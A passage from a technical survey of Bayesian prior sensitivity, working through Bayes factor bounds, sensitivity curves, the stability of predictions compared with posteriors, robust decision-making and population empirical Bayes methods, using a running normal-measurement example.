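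A large lower bound shows that the evidence against the null is weak, but a small one does not show that the null is improbable, since a wide enough prior can still favour it. A firm conclusion against the null therefore requires a limit on the prior's width. If r lies between 1 and 100, the probability of the null at z = 3.29 is between 0.024 and 0.086 for every normal prior in the class. At z = 1.96, the range is 0.32 to 0.60.

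A contamination class also puts an upper bound on the Bayes factor, because most of the base prior stays in place. In the running example, a 10% contamination of the alternative's prior gives Bayes factors from 0.71 to 0.91. The upper value is 0.82/0.9, reached when the contamination is so far from the data that it adds nothing to the marginal likelihood.

*A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) applies the same idea to case studies that trace how an outcome came about. It gives the rival explanation the prior that makes the observed evidence most probable and reports the resulting worst-case Bayes factor for the favoured explanation.

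### One-sided tests

A one-sided test compares the null that θ is at most 0 with the alternative that θ is positive. Casella and Berger considered priors symmetric about 0 with a single peak. For normal errors, and for other symmetric errors with suitable tails, they proved that the smallest posterior probability of the null over this class equals the one-sided p-value. In the running example, the p-value is 0.067. The posterior probability of the null is 0.11 under the base prior, and widening the prior lowers it towards 0.067 but not below.

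Widening the prior has so little effect here because it spreads out both hypotheses equally, so the prior's height near the data cancels, as it does in estimation. Casella and Berger also show that if the prior on positive values spreads out while the prior on negative values stays fixed, the probability of the null tends to 1. The Lindley-Bartlett effect therefore comes from comparing hypotheses whose priors have different widths, and a point null is the most common case.

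The two pairs disagreed about which test matters in practice. Casella and Berger argued that few experimenters want to conclude only that "there is a difference", since they usually hope to show that a new treatment is better. They also objected to calling a prior impartial when it puts probability 1/2 on a single point. When the measurement is positive, putting all of the null's probability at θ = 0 favours the null more than moving any of it to negative values of θ.

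Berger and Sellke replied that many people believe vitamin C has little or no effect on the common cold, and that a prior that spreads the null's probability evenly over harmful effects does not represent that belief. They added that one-sided questions are often about the size of an effect, which calls for estimation. They made this argument only "halfheartedly", since statisticians meet both kinds of problem.

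Carl Morris's example in the published discussion shows how much the question matters. He imagined three election polls, each with a one-sided p-value of about 0.02, in a district where past results had been close. His prior for a candidate's support was normal with mean 50% and standard deviation 5 points. Berger and Sellke reused the numbers for a comparison of two treatments, with prior probability 1/2 that they were equally effective.

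| Result | Probability that the candidate is behind | Probability that the treatments are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 115 of 200 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 1,046 of 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

The posterior probability approaches the p-value as the poll grows in the election example, but it stays far above the p-value in the treatment example, because a result of 52.3% is almost as unlikely under a typical real effect as under no effect.

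Whether a point null is sensible depends on whether anyone believes it. Stephen Vardeman, another discussant, doubted that any scientist asked to sketch their beliefs about the speed of light would draw a spike at one value. Cousins replies that particle physicists often do believe a null holds to a precision much finer than their instruments can measure. Berger and Sellke show that a narrow interval around 0 gives the same bounds as a point null at 0, provided that the data lie at least one standard error outside the interval. As the interval widens, the problem becomes more like a one-sided test.

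### A sensitivity curve from one extra fit

Since no single width is right for everyone, Berger and Sellke recommended reporting the Bayes factor for many priors and letting readers choose. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) also advocates reporting a continuum of Bayes factors instead of one. The formula for B makes this easy in the normal model, but a complex model usually has to be refitted for every prior.

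Bartoš and colleagues avoid the repeated fits by treating the hyperparameter γ, such as the prior's width, as one more unknown. They give it a prior of its own, h(γ), and call the result the extended model. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of γ in this model is proportional to h(γ) times the marginal likelihood of the alternative at γ. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods can therefore be read from the posterior density of γ. For the Bayes factor in favour of the null, their identity becomes

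B(γ) = B(γ₀) × [p(γ₀ | x) / p(γ | x)] × [h(γ) / h(γ₀)],

where γ₀ is a reference value, the anchor. If h is uniform, the last factor is 1. The procedure has four steps.

1. Fit the null and the alternative at γ₀, and compute the Bayes factor there by any standard method.
2. Fit the extended model, with h covering the range of interest.
3. Estimate the posterior density of γ from the draws.
4. Use the identity to compute the Bayes factor at every other γ.

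In the running example, if γ is the prior variance and h is uniform, the posterior density of γ at 4 is 0.90 times its value at 2. The Bayes factor at 4 is therefore 0.82/0.90 = 0.91, which agrees with the formula.

Step 3 is where most of the error can enter. A simple smoothing of the draws of γ works, but Bartoš and colleagues prefer an estimator that also uses the draws of θ. For a uniform h on an interval of length ℓ, it is

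p(γ | x) ≈ (1/ℓ) × average over the draws of π(θ_s; γ)/π(θ_s; γ_s),

where θ_s and γ_s are the values in draw s. The likelihood cancels, as it did in importance weighting. The average importance weight from an ordinary fit also equals the ratio of two marginal likelihoods, but drawing γ from the whole range makes it more likely that some draws suit each prior.

One test of the method used a psychology experiment in which 53 people who held a smile and 57 who pouted rated how funny something was. The data favoured the null for every width of the Cauchy prior up to 2. The preferred estimator stayed within 1% to 2% of the exact Bayes factor, while smoothing was off by 10% to 20% at the ends of the range. The preferred estimator was also accurate with only 3,000 draws.

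A second test used nine experiments by Daryl Bem that reported evidence of precognition. Refitting at ten prior widths took about 13 minutes, while the new method took less than one. The Bayes factor for an effect exceeded 100 at almost every width. When Bartoš and colleagues averaged over 36 models, most of which corrected for publication bias, the Bayes factor was close to 1 or below across the range of widths. The result therefore depended far more on the choice of model than on the width of the prior.

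The method also has limits. An error in the anchor shifts the whole curve up or down by the same factor. The density estimate is unreliable where the posterior of γ has few draws, so Bartoš and colleagues had to leave one corner of the plot blank when they varied both the mean and the width of a normal prior in the smiling experiment. Density estimation also gets harder with each added hyperparameter, so for three or more they suggest varying one at a time, which can miss joint effects. The curve covers only the chosen family of priors, whereas the lower bounds of 1963 and 1987 cover every prior in a much larger class.

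## Does a change of prior that moves the posterior also move the predictions?

A Bayes factor averages the likelihood over the prior, while a prediction of new data averages over the posterior, which the observed data have already shaped. In the running example, raising the prior variance from 2 to 200 cuts the marginal likelihood from 0.158 to 0.028, a factor of 5.7, but changes the posterior predictive density at a second reading of 1.5 only from 0.287 to 0.282.

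For this reason, *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) suggests comparing models by their posterior predictive distributions. This comparison measures how well each hypothesis forecasts, but gives little evidence about whether θ is exactly 0. If 100 measurements average 0.196, the null and the alternative give almost the same forecast for the next reading.

### Why predictions move less than posteriors

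The posterior predictive distribution for a new observation y is

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | x) dθ.

With the model fixed, the prior can affect the predictions only through the posterior. Suppose one analyst uses the base prior and another uses a flat prior, which gives a normal posterior with mean 1.5 and variance 1.

| | Posterior for θ | Prediction of the next reading |
|---|---|---|
| Base prior: mean and variance | 1 and 0.67 | 1 and 1.67 |
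| Flat prior: mean and variance | 1.5 and 1 | 1.5 and 2 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence, base to flat | 0.161 | 0.070 |
| Total variation distance | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The predicted mean moves by 0.5, the same as the posterior mean. But the two predictions are closer together, relative to their spread, than the two posteriors, because the error in the next reading widens the predictions. The shift is 0.61 standard deviations of the base posterior but only 0.39 standard deviations of the base prediction.

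If two analysts use the same model p(y | θ), the data-processing inequality implies that their predictive distributions are never further apart than their posteriors, in total variation or Kullback-Leibler divergence. For total variation, this is because the predicted probability of an event is the posterior average of its probability given θ. That probability lies between 0 and 1, so its averages under the two posteriors cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between them.

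*Low-Rank Graphon Estimation* (2025) proves that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the analysts' predictions cannot exceed the divergence between their posteriors. The analysts agree about y once θ is given, so the divergence between their joint distributions of θ and y equals the divergence between their posteriors, 0.161. It also equals the divergence between their predictions, 0.070, plus the average divergence that would remain between their posteriors after they saw y, 0.091. The bound follows because the remaining divergence cannot be negative. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) describes a computer-checked proof of the same bound for a family of divergences.

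The inequality applies to any two posteriors from the same model, whatever made them differ. *Predictive-Context LOO* (2026) uses it to bound how far a prediction can move when an analyst deletes one observation.

Sometimes the noise must make the predictions differ less than the posteriors, by a known factor. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) shows that this factor is one minus the smallest overlap between the distributions of the data under any two parameter values. For the medical test that is positive for 95% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, the overlap is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the factor is 0.85. After one positive result, the physicians who started at 1% and 10% differ by 42.6 percentage points on the probability of disease. Their predicted probabilities of a second positive test are 17.4% and 53.6%, a gap of 36.2 points. In the running example, two distant values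 of θ give readings that hardly overlap, so no factor below 1 applies to every pair of posteriors.

With more data, a change of prior moves the predictions less relative to the posterior. After 100 measurements averaging 1.5, the divergence between the posteriors under the base and flat priors is 0.0028, and the divergence between the predictions is a hundred times smaller.

A change of prior affects the predictions more when the analyst predicts many readings at once, because the readings' errors average out. After the single measurement of 1.5, the divergence between the two predictions is 0.070 for the next reading, 0.143 for the next ten together and 0.159 for the next hundred. As the number of readings grows, it approaches 0.161, the divergence between the posteriors.

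Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, explain this limit using a theorem Joseph Doob proved in 1949. An analyst can draw a second reading from the predictive distribution, update on it, draw a third, and continue indefinitely. The posterior mean converges to a number that varies from one simulation to the next, and that number's distribution is the original posterior. Uncertainty about θ is therefore the same as uncertainty about an endless run of future data.

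### Three fitted models

Odnoblyudova and colleagues also checked the predictions of their Kilpisjärvi temperature model, which they fitted to June temperatures from 62 years, starting in 1952. The model predicts each year's temperature from the previous five. The base prior for each of the five lag coefficients was normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and the class of priors included means between −10 and 10 and standard deviations between 1.25 and 20.

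The worst priors that Odnoblyudova and colleagues found with the Fisher divergence were narrow and centred away from the base priors. Even so, the predicted means followed almost the same path as under the base priors, and the 95% regions had similar widths. The researchers conclude that the data were informative enough to keep the change of prior from affecting the predictions. They judged this from plots, which would not reveal a change in a small probability, such as that of a record June.

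Kallioinen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 133 measurements of head acceleration during a simulated motorcycle crash, but only after correcting a prior. Their model treats the curve of acceleration over time as unknown, and four hyperparameters control how large and how smooth its parts are. At first, these four had prior sensitivities between 0.14 and 0.92, well above the threshold of 0.05, and the predictions for about 20 milliseconds into the crash were sensitive too. After they doubled the scale of one prior, the predictions were no longer sensitive, but the four hyperparameters still had sensitivities between 0.12 and 0.35. Kallioinen and colleagues did not regard this as a problem, since none of the four has a clear meaning by itself.

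In some models, though, changing the prior does move the predictions. In a model of COVID-19 deaths in 14 countries, Kallioinen and colleagues examined the prior for how much the virus's initial rate of spread varied between countries. The predicted deaths were clearly sensitive to this prior between about day 30 and day 70, most of all in Germany. For day 50 in Germany, strengthening the prior and strengthening the likelihood moved the predicted deaths in opposite directions, a sign that the two conflict.

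### Small probabilities

Total variation distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence can both be tiny while a prediction that matters changes by a large factor. Suppose an event has not occurred in 100 trials. With a Beta(α, β) prior for its rate, the predicted chance of the event on the next trial after k events in n trials is

(α + k)/(α + β + n).

*A Fresh Look at Bivariate Binomial Distributions* (2025) derives this as a general form of Laplace's rule of succession, which is the case α = β = 1. The table shows the result for three priors that analysts might all call vague.

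| Prior | Chance of the event on the next trial | Chance of no event in the next 100 trials | Chance of no event in the next 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 1/102 = 0.0098 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5/101 = 0.0050 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.1/100.2 = 0.0010 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

The largest and smallest predictions for the next trial differ by less than one percentage point, but the largest is almost ten times the smallest. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the Beta(1, 1) posterior to the Beta(0.1, 0.1) posterior is 1.72, while the divergence between the predictions is 0.014. An analyst who looked only at the predictive divergence would conclude that the prior hardly matters.

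The ratio matters if the event is costly. If the event costs £1 million, the expected loss per trial is about £9,800 under Beta(1, 1), £4,950 under Beta(0.5, 0.5) and £1,000 under Beta(0.1, 0.1). A safeguard that costs £5,000 per trial is therefore worth buying only under Beta(1, 1). *Statistical techniques to estimate the SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rate* (2020) also lists the limiting case Beta(0, 0), known as Haldane's prior, for which the prediction is k/n. Here that is zero, so no safeguard would be worth buying.

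Over a longer run, the absolute differences also become large. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) shows that under a uniform prior, the probability that the next n trials all succeed tends to zero as n grows, however many successes the analyst has already seen. It adds that experimental scientists would balk at this after a long series of successes.

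### Predictions under new conditions

Noise in a new observation hides the effect of a change of prior on predictions only when that observation is made under conditions similar to the old ones. Suppose an instrument may drift by a constant amount b per day, and an analyst takes 50 readings the day before calibration and 50 the day after. The readings have error variance 1, and their best-fitting drift is 0.2 per day. A normal prior for b with mean 0 and variance 2 gives a posterior mean of 0.199. A sceptic's normal prior with the same mean but variance 0.01 gives 0.1.

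For another reading on the day after calibration, the divergence between the two analysts' predictions is 0.005, so no realistic check on new readings from that day would distinguish them. By day 20 the analysts expect the instrument to have drifted by 3.98 and 2.00, and the divergence is 0.73. As they predict further ahead, it approaches 1.13, the divergence between their posteriors for b. Checking predictions within the range of the data would not have revealed this later disagreement.

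The same problem arises when the data inform a combination of parameters but the estimates of the separate parameters depend on the prior. Suppose the instrument that measures only θ₁ + θ₂ gives 100 readings averaging 1.5. Raising the prior variance of θ₁ from 2 to 8 then moves its posterior mean from 0.75 to 1.20 but barely moves the prediction for the next reading of the sum, from 1.496 to 1.499. If someone removes the source of θ₂, so that the instrument measures θ₁ alone, the two priors give predictions of 0.75 and 1.20.

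*Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (2020) explains when a difference between posteriors can disappear in this way. It compares the divergence between two distributions over parameters with the divergence between the distributions over functions that they produce, before observation noise. The two divergences are equal if every parameter setting gives a different function. If several settings give the same function, as all pairs with the same sum do here, the second can be smaller.

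Kallioinen and colleagues suggest transforming the posterior draws into uncorrelated combinations of the parameters and measuring the sensitivity of each to find which ones the data inform. When θ₁ and θ₂ both have the base prior, these combinations are their sum and their difference. The likelihood affects the sum but not the difference, which depends only on the prior. Such combinations become hard to interpret when there are many parameters, so Kallioinen and colleagues recommend checking the quantities of interest directly.

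### The sensitivity of an expected cost

Many predictions serve to choose an action with a low expected cost. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, separate the effect of errors in the posterior from the effect of errors in the likelihood. Let f(θ, Y) be the cost when the parameter is θ and the outcome is Y. They replace the posterior by the least favourable distribution within a divergence ε of it, and the distribution of Y given θ by the least favourable one within a divergence δ. For small ε and δ, and for divergences such as Kullback-Leibler, the worst expected cost is approximately

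E[f] + √ε × √2 SD(E[f | θ]) + √δ × √2 E[SD(f | θ)],

where the outer average and standard deviation are over the posterior.

- The posterior sensitivity, √2 SD(E[f | θ]), measures how much the expected cost varies across the values of θ that the posterior considers possible.
- The likelihood sensitivity, √2 E[SD(f | θ)], measures how much the cost varies when θ is known.

If the cost in the running example is the next reading, the posterior sensitivity is √2 × 0.82 = 1.15 and the likelihood sensitivity is √2 × 1 = 1.41. After 100 measurements the posterior standard deviation is 0.10, so the posterior sensitivity falls to 0.14. It goes to zero as the posterior concentrates on one value of θ, because the expected cost given θ then stops varying. The likelihood sensitivity is still 1.41, because even if θ were known exactly, the next reading would contain error, and the assumed distribution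 of that error could be wrong.

Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the action with the lowest worst-case expected cost over such a set of distributions. By the formula above, this nearly minimises the expected cost plus a weighted sum of the two sensitivities. Varying ε and δ changes the weights, giving different trade-offs between performance and robustness. Gotoh and colleagues call the resulting actions nearly Pareto-optimal, meaning that none of the three quantities can be improved much without making another worse.

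They apply this to a seller who chooses a price p. Demand is normal with mean a + bp and standard deviation 3. The posterior for a has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.75, and the posterior for b has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 2.5. Expected revenue peaks at $12.50 when the price is $5. The formulas give the following values for that price and a slightly lower one.

| Price | Expected revenue | Posterior sensitivity | Likelihood sensitivity |
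|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $12.50 | 88.5 | 21.2 |
| $4 | $12.00 | 56.7 | 17.0 |

Giving up 4% of expected revenue cuts the posterior sensitivity by 36% and the likelihood sensitivity by 20%. Gotoh and colleagues found that robust pricing helped most when the posterior variance was large. When they reduced the variance to a quarter of its original value, robust pricing helped less but was less necessary. With no uncertainty about a and b, the posterior sensitivity was zero and the likelihood sensitivity was unchanged. The example is artificial, because a standard deviation of 2.5 for b gives a 42% probability that raising the price increases demand.

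A harmful prior can still give a low posterior sensitivity, because the method starts from the posterior and never varies the prior. For example, with a uniform prior between −1 and 1 and 100 measurements averaging 1.5, the predicted next reading is wrong by half a unit. Yet the posterior sensitivity of that reading is 0.03, about a fifth of its value under the base prior.

### Parameters or predictions?

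Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2023), in *On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference*, argue that analysts should ask for stable predictions. Expected utilities are averages over the predictive distribution, so stable predictions lead to stable decisions. They add that the parameters of two different models generally converge to different values, but their predictions need not differ. This second argument is strong when the likelihood varies, which is the case they study, and weaker when only the prior changes, because θ then keeps its meaning. When the likelihood varies, the data-processing inequality also no longer guarantees that the predictions change no more than the posterior does.

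Others also focus on predictions, but for different reasons. Fong and colleagues recall de Finetti's view that a parameter is "metaphysical" and that probability statements should concern only what people can observe. *Efficient Bayesian Multivariate Surface Regression* (2011), which fits curved surfaces by joining pieces at points called knots, treats predicting the response as what matters. Changing the prior for the knots left the predicted mean and standard deviation largely unchanged.

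The case for checking the sensitivity of parameters, rather than predictions, is strongest when the question is about a parameter. In Giacomini and Kitagawa's work on monetary policy, for example, the effect of a policy is a parameter, and good forecasts under the present policy may not reveal it. Odnoblyudova and colleagues argue more generally for measuring change in the whole posterior, because a summary such as the mean can stay fixed while the rest of the distribution changes.

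By the data-processing inequality, no predicted probability can differ between two posteriors by more than the total variation distance between them, over any horizon and under any conditions the model covers. It therefore makes sense to compute that distance first. If it is small, the analyst can stop there, unless the decision depends on a rare event or a very large loss. If it is large, the predictions may still agree, and the analyst has to check the ones the decision requires.

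Even with the same data and class of priors, the worst prior depends on the quantity being assessed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) studies assessors who can state only the probabilities of a few ranges for a program's failure rate, and derives the prior that gives the lowest predicted chance of failure-free operation. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the rate is at most 0.001 and has no view about where the other 10% lies. The program then runs 100 times without failing.

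| Question | Worst answer before the runs | Worst answer after the runs | Failure rate that receives the other 10% in the worst prior after the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the rate is at most 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.90 | just above 0.001 |
| Chance of failure on the next run | 0.10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |
| Chance of no failure in the next 1,000 runs | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.0035 |

The 100 runs make the next run look about 70 times safer, but they don't strengthen the claim about the rate and barely strengthen the claim about the next 1,000 runs. Salako and Muhammad conclude that no prior is conservative in itself, so an assessor has to choose the claim before looking for the worst case.

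## Can the population distribution of the data make up for a doubtful model or prior?

Sensitivity analysis can show that an answer depends on a doubtful model or prior, but it doesn't supply a better answer. Some newer methods instead replace the posterior with a different distribution for θ, chosen to predict well even when the model is wrong. They choose it using the population distribution F, which is the true distribution of the data. F is unknown, but the observed data approximate it.

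Suppose the instrument's errors in the running example have variance 4, but the analyst assumes a variance of 1. After 100 readings averaging 1.5, a flat prior gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.10, although the true standard error of the average is 0.20. The predicted variance of the next reading is also wrong, at about 1 instead of 4. No reasonable change to the prior for θ corrects either mistake, because both come from the likelihood.

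### A latent dataset

Kucukelbir and Blei (2014), in *Population Empirical Bayes*, add a level to the model. Where ordinary empirical Bayes estimates the prior for θ from the data, Kucukelbir and Blei imagine a second dataset Z of the same size as the observed dataset X, which they call the latent dataset. The prior for Z is F. Given Z, the distribution of θ is the posterior p(θ | Z) that the original model and prior would produce if Z were the data. Each observation then has its own θ from this distribution. Bayes' rule for the latent dataset reads

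p(Z | X) ∝ p(X | Z) F(Z),

where p(X | Z) multiplies together the densities that the model, once fitted to Z, predicts for each observed data point. The forecast for a new observation averages the predictions p(y | Z) over p(Z | X).

Since F is unknown, Kucukelbir and Blei replace it with the distribution that gives equal probability to each observed data point. Drawing datasets from this distribution is called bootstrapping.

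1. Draw B datasets of the original size from the observed data, with replacement, and add the original dataset to them.
2. Compute the posterior for each dataset.
3. Compute p(X | Z) for each, which measures how well that posterior predicts the original data.
4. In the single-best version, keep only the posterior with the highest p(X | Z). In the weighted version, average the predictions from all the datasets, with weights proportional to p(X | Z).

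Waiting times on a computer network illustrate the idea. The waits usually follow a Poisson distribution with mean 5, but 5% of the time the network fails and the mean is 50. The model assumes a single Poisson distribution, with a prior centred at 5. The overall average wait is 7.25, so the ordinary posterior settles near that value and predicts neither kind of wait well. With 100 bootstrapped datasets, both versions of the new method gave posteriors closer to 5 and predictions that matched the usual waits. Standard empirical Bayes did not help, because it estimated a nearly flat prior.

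The formula for p(X | Z) does not explain this result. In a large dataset, a product of Poisson densities is highest when the rate equals the average of all the data, including the failures, so the method should favour bootstrapped datasets that average about 7.25. A rate of 5 predicts the usual waits slightly better, but makes a wait of 50 about 12 million times less probable than a rate of 7.25 does. Averaging the densities instead of multiplying them would favour a rate near 5, because a failure the model cannot explain would then barely lower the score. Kucukelbir and Blei describe their criterion in both ways. The difference matters to an analyst who needs to forecast the failures too.

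The method also did well on real data. Kucukelbir and Blei predicted the body fat of 252 men from 14 other measurements, fitting a linear regression to 200 men and testing it on the other 52. Over six random splits, the single-best version raised the average log predictive density by 0.31 to 0.59, so the typical density at a new observation was 36% to 80% higher. The weighted version had almost the same log density and cut the squared error by 32% to 49%.

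Refitting a large model to every bootstrapped dataset takes too long, so they also developed bumping variational inference, which includes the bootstrap in the optimisation. At each step, the algorithm draws B datasets, computes a parameter update from each, and keeps the update that best predicts the original data. With B = 10, it took 5.6 times as long as standard variational inference. They tested it on a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the colours of 5,000 images, and on a topic model fitted to 5,000 abstracts of scientific papers. A topic model describes each document as a mix of topics. In both cases, bumping variational inference predicted 1,000 new items better than standard variational inference, whatever the number of components or topics.

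Kucukelbir and Blei accept that the method cannot make up for an inappropriate model. With only two topics, for example, both algorithms predicted the abstracts badly. The method cannot make up for an inappropriate prior either. With the single reading of 1.5 in the running example, every bootstrapped dataset is identical to the original, so the method changes nothing. A uniform prior between −1 and 1 keeps θ below 1 in every posterior p(θ | Z), whatever the average of the readings.

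### The population posterior

McInerney, Ranganath and Blei (2015), in *The Population Posterior and Bayesian Inference on Streams*, start from a different problem. When data arrive without end, the ordinary posterior shrinks towards a single value, even if the model is wrong. It also treats all the data alike, although the source may change over time. They therefore define the population posterior as the average of the posteriors that an analyst would get from different datasets of size α drawn from F:

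E[p(θ | X)], where X contains α observations from F.

The analyst chooses α, which need not equal the number of observations so far.

A normal mean shows what this average contains. Let the model variance be 1, the population variance s² and the prior flat. A dataset of size α with average x̄ gives a normal posterior with mean x̄ and variance 1/α. The averages themselves vary between datasets with variance s²/α. The population posterior combines both sources of variation, so its variance is

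(1 + s²)/α.

For the noisy instrument, s² = 4, so α = 100 gives the population posterior a variance of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.22. This is close to the true standard error of 0.20, whereas the ordinary posterior has a standard deviation of only 0.10. But if the model is right and s² = 1, the population posterior is too wide, with a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of 0.10.

McInerney and colleagues do not compute this distribution directly. They use variational inference, which in practice finds the best approximation q by maximising a quantity called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Their objective, the F-ELBO, averages the ELBO over datasets from the population:

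F-ELBO(q) = E_X [ E_q( log p(X, θ) − log q(θ) ) ].

Maximising it minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to the individual posteriors. McInerney and colleagues show that this average is only an upper bound on the divergence from q to the population posterior, so the q that minimises the average may not minimise the divergence to the population posterior.

In the normal example, the log posterior for a dataset with average x̄ is −α(θ − x̄)²/2 plus a constant. Averaging over datasets replaces x̄ with the population mean μ and adds a term that depends on s² but not on θ, so it does not affect the best q. The optimum is therefore normal with mean μ and variance 1/α, whatever s² is. For the noisy instrument with α = 100, the standard deviation is 0.10, the same as for the ordinary posterior, so the correction for the wrong model has disappeared. This happens because the divergence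 from q to a posterior is large if q gives probability to values that the posterior almost rules out, so a q that has to suit every dataset's posterior stays narrow. Minimising the average divergence from each posterior to q instead would give the population posterior itself.

If the n observed data points stand in for F and q can take any shape, the q that optimizes the F-ELBO is the ordinary posterior with the likelihood raised to the power α/n. The choice of α therefore sets the weight of the likelihood, much as in the power-scaling diagnostic.

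With a proper prior, α also determines how much weight the prior gets. Under the base prior, the prior mean of 0 has weight 1/(2α + 1), both in the population posterior and at the optimum of the F-ELBO. With α = 10 and a stream averaging 1.5, the estimate is 1.43 whether the stream has a thousand readings or ten million. Raising the prior variance from 2 to 200 moves the estimate to 1.499, and more data does not reduce this difference of 0.07.

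α controls both the width of the F-ELBO's optimum and the weight of the prior, so an analyst cannot set one without changing the other. Under a flat prior, α = 1/3 gives the optimum a variance of 3, which leads to the correct predicted variance of 4 for the noisy instrument's readings. Under the base prior, the same α gives a variance of 1.2 and a mean of 0.6, because the prior has more weight than the data.

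### Population variational Bayes on data streams

The algorithm that maximises the F-ELBO applies to models with global unknowns, such as the topics in a collection of articles, and local ones, such as the mix of topics in one article.

1. Choose random starting values for the parameters λ of the approximation to the global unknowns.
2. Take the next batch of B data points from the stream.
3. For each data point, find the best approximation to its local unknowns, given λ.
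4. Compute the value that λ would take if the analyst updated the prior on α data points resembling this batch.
5. Move λ a small fraction of the way towards that value, and return to step 2.

The steps match those of stochastic variational inference, a standard method for large datasets, except that α replaces the actual number of data points. If the fraction in step 5 stays fixed, old batches gradually lose influence, so the approximation can follow a slowly changing data source.

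McInerney and colleagues fitted a topic model to 1.7 million New York Times articles, 130,000 *Science* articles and 7.4 million tweets from a single day. They scored each method on the documents that came next in the stream. They compared the new method with stochastic variational inference and with streaming variational Bayes, which uses the posterior from each batch as the prior for the next. The new method beat both on the two collections of articles but lost to streaming variational Bayes on Twitter. It also beat both in every test of a second model, which has an unlimited number of clusters. Those tests used the New York Times articles, 18 million mobile-phone locations from Ivory Coast and 35,000 GPS positions.

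These comparisons are somewhat biased toward the new method, because McInerney and colleagues chose the best α in each case using the same predictive scores on which they compared the methods. The best α often differed from the true number of data points. In a real stream, an analyst would have to choose α without seeing the later data.

### Fitting the predictions directly

Neither method does much for the noisy instrument's predictions unless α is very small. Lai, Linero and Yao (2026), in *Predictive variational inference*, choose q by how well it predicts. For any q, the predicted distribution of an observation is

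p_q(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) q(θ) dθ,

and they look for the q that maximises

Σ S(p_q, y_i) − λ r(q).

S is a scoring rule, which rewards forecasts that match the data. The optional second term keeps q near either the prior or the ordinary posterior, and λ controls how strongly. When λ is zero, only prediction matters. When λ is very large and r measures the divergence from the posterior, the result is ordinary Bayesian inference.

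With the logarithmic score, the first term sums the logs of the averaged densities, log ∫ p(y_i | θ) q(θ) dθ. Ordinary variational inference averages the logs instead, ∫ log p(y_i | θ) q(θ) dθ. An average of logs penalises every θ in q that explains some of the data badly, so with enough data q concentrates on the single best value. With the log of an average, each data point only needs to be reasonably probable under some part of q.

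Lai and colleagues work through an example in which a normal model assumes a variance of 1 but the true variance is 4, as with the noisy instrument. As data accumulate, q approaches a normal distribution with variance 3, which added to the model's variance of 1 gives the true variance of 4. The table compares the methods for 100 readings, α = 100, a flat prior and λ = 0.

| Method | Variance of the distribution for θ | Predicted variance of the next reading (true value 4) |
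|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 0.010 | 1.01 |
| Population empirical Bayes, weighted | 0.018 | 1.02 |
| Population posterior | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| Optimum of the F-ELBO | 0.010 | 1.01 |
| Predictive variational inference | about 3 | about 4 |

Only the last method predicts the next reading well, but its distribution for θ describes how much θ would have to vary from one reading to the next to produce the observed spread. That distribution has a variance of 3, whereas the analyst's uncertainty about a fixed θ has a variance of only about 0.04 after 100 readings. To forecast the average of the next 100 readings, the analyst must therefore draw a new θ for each one, which gives the correct variance of 0.04, while drawing one θ for all of them gives 3.01.

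If the model is correct, q narrows to the true parameter value, although more slowly than the ordinary posterior. Lai and colleagues therefore treat a q that stays wide as a sign that the model is wrong, and use it to find the parameter responsible. They fitted two models of how often professional golfers hole a putt from different distances. A logistic regression fitted badly, and its q was much wider than its posterior. A model based on the geometry of the putt fitted well, and its q agreed with its posterior.

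They also analysed voter turnout in the 2000 US presidential election, using a survey of 68,643 people. In a model that assumed income had the same effect in every state, q was unusually wide for Alaska and Kentucky. When they let the effect vary by state, both states' slopes differed from the rest. Letting all the coefficients vary between individuals would have required about 70 million parameters, so a guide to which coefficients need to vary saves a lot of work.

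In their third example, θ is how far a protein molecule is open, and it really does vary. Electron microscopes photograph frozen molecules, which were open to different degrees when they froze. Lai and colleagues simulated 10,000 noisy images of a protein whose degree of opening had a distribution with two peaks. The ordinary posterior narrowed to a single degree of opening, while q closely matched the true distribution. To find q, they used a scoring rule that compares simulated images with observed ones, so they did not have to compute the likelihood.

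The optimisation is harder than an ordinary fit, which Lai and colleagues say limits the method's use in very large models. There may also be more than one best q. If the noise variance is unknown as well as the mean, extra spread in the data could come from the noise or from variation in the mean, and only the second term of the objective distinguishes them. That term also makes q sensitive to a bad prior again, since for any positive λ the uniform prior between −1 and 1 keeps q inside the wrong interval.

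### The objections of Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi

*A Fresh Look at Empirical Bayes* (Blei, 2026), the preview of Blei's Medallion Lecture for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, calls the population posterior one form of the optimal empirical Bayes prior. Before the lecture, *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) criticised the programme, starting from Dennis Lindley's remark that the only thing worse than a frequentist is an empirical Bayesian.

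Polson and colleagues argue that the population posterior is a frequentist quantity because it averages over unobserved datasets, whereas an ordinary posterior depends on F only through the observed data. The population posterior mixes the uncertainty within each dataset with the variation between datasets, and its intervals do not separate the two. In the normal example, these two parts are 1/α and s²/α, respectively. They would rename it the population predictive distribution, but that name is also misleading, since it is a distribution for parameters and not for new data.

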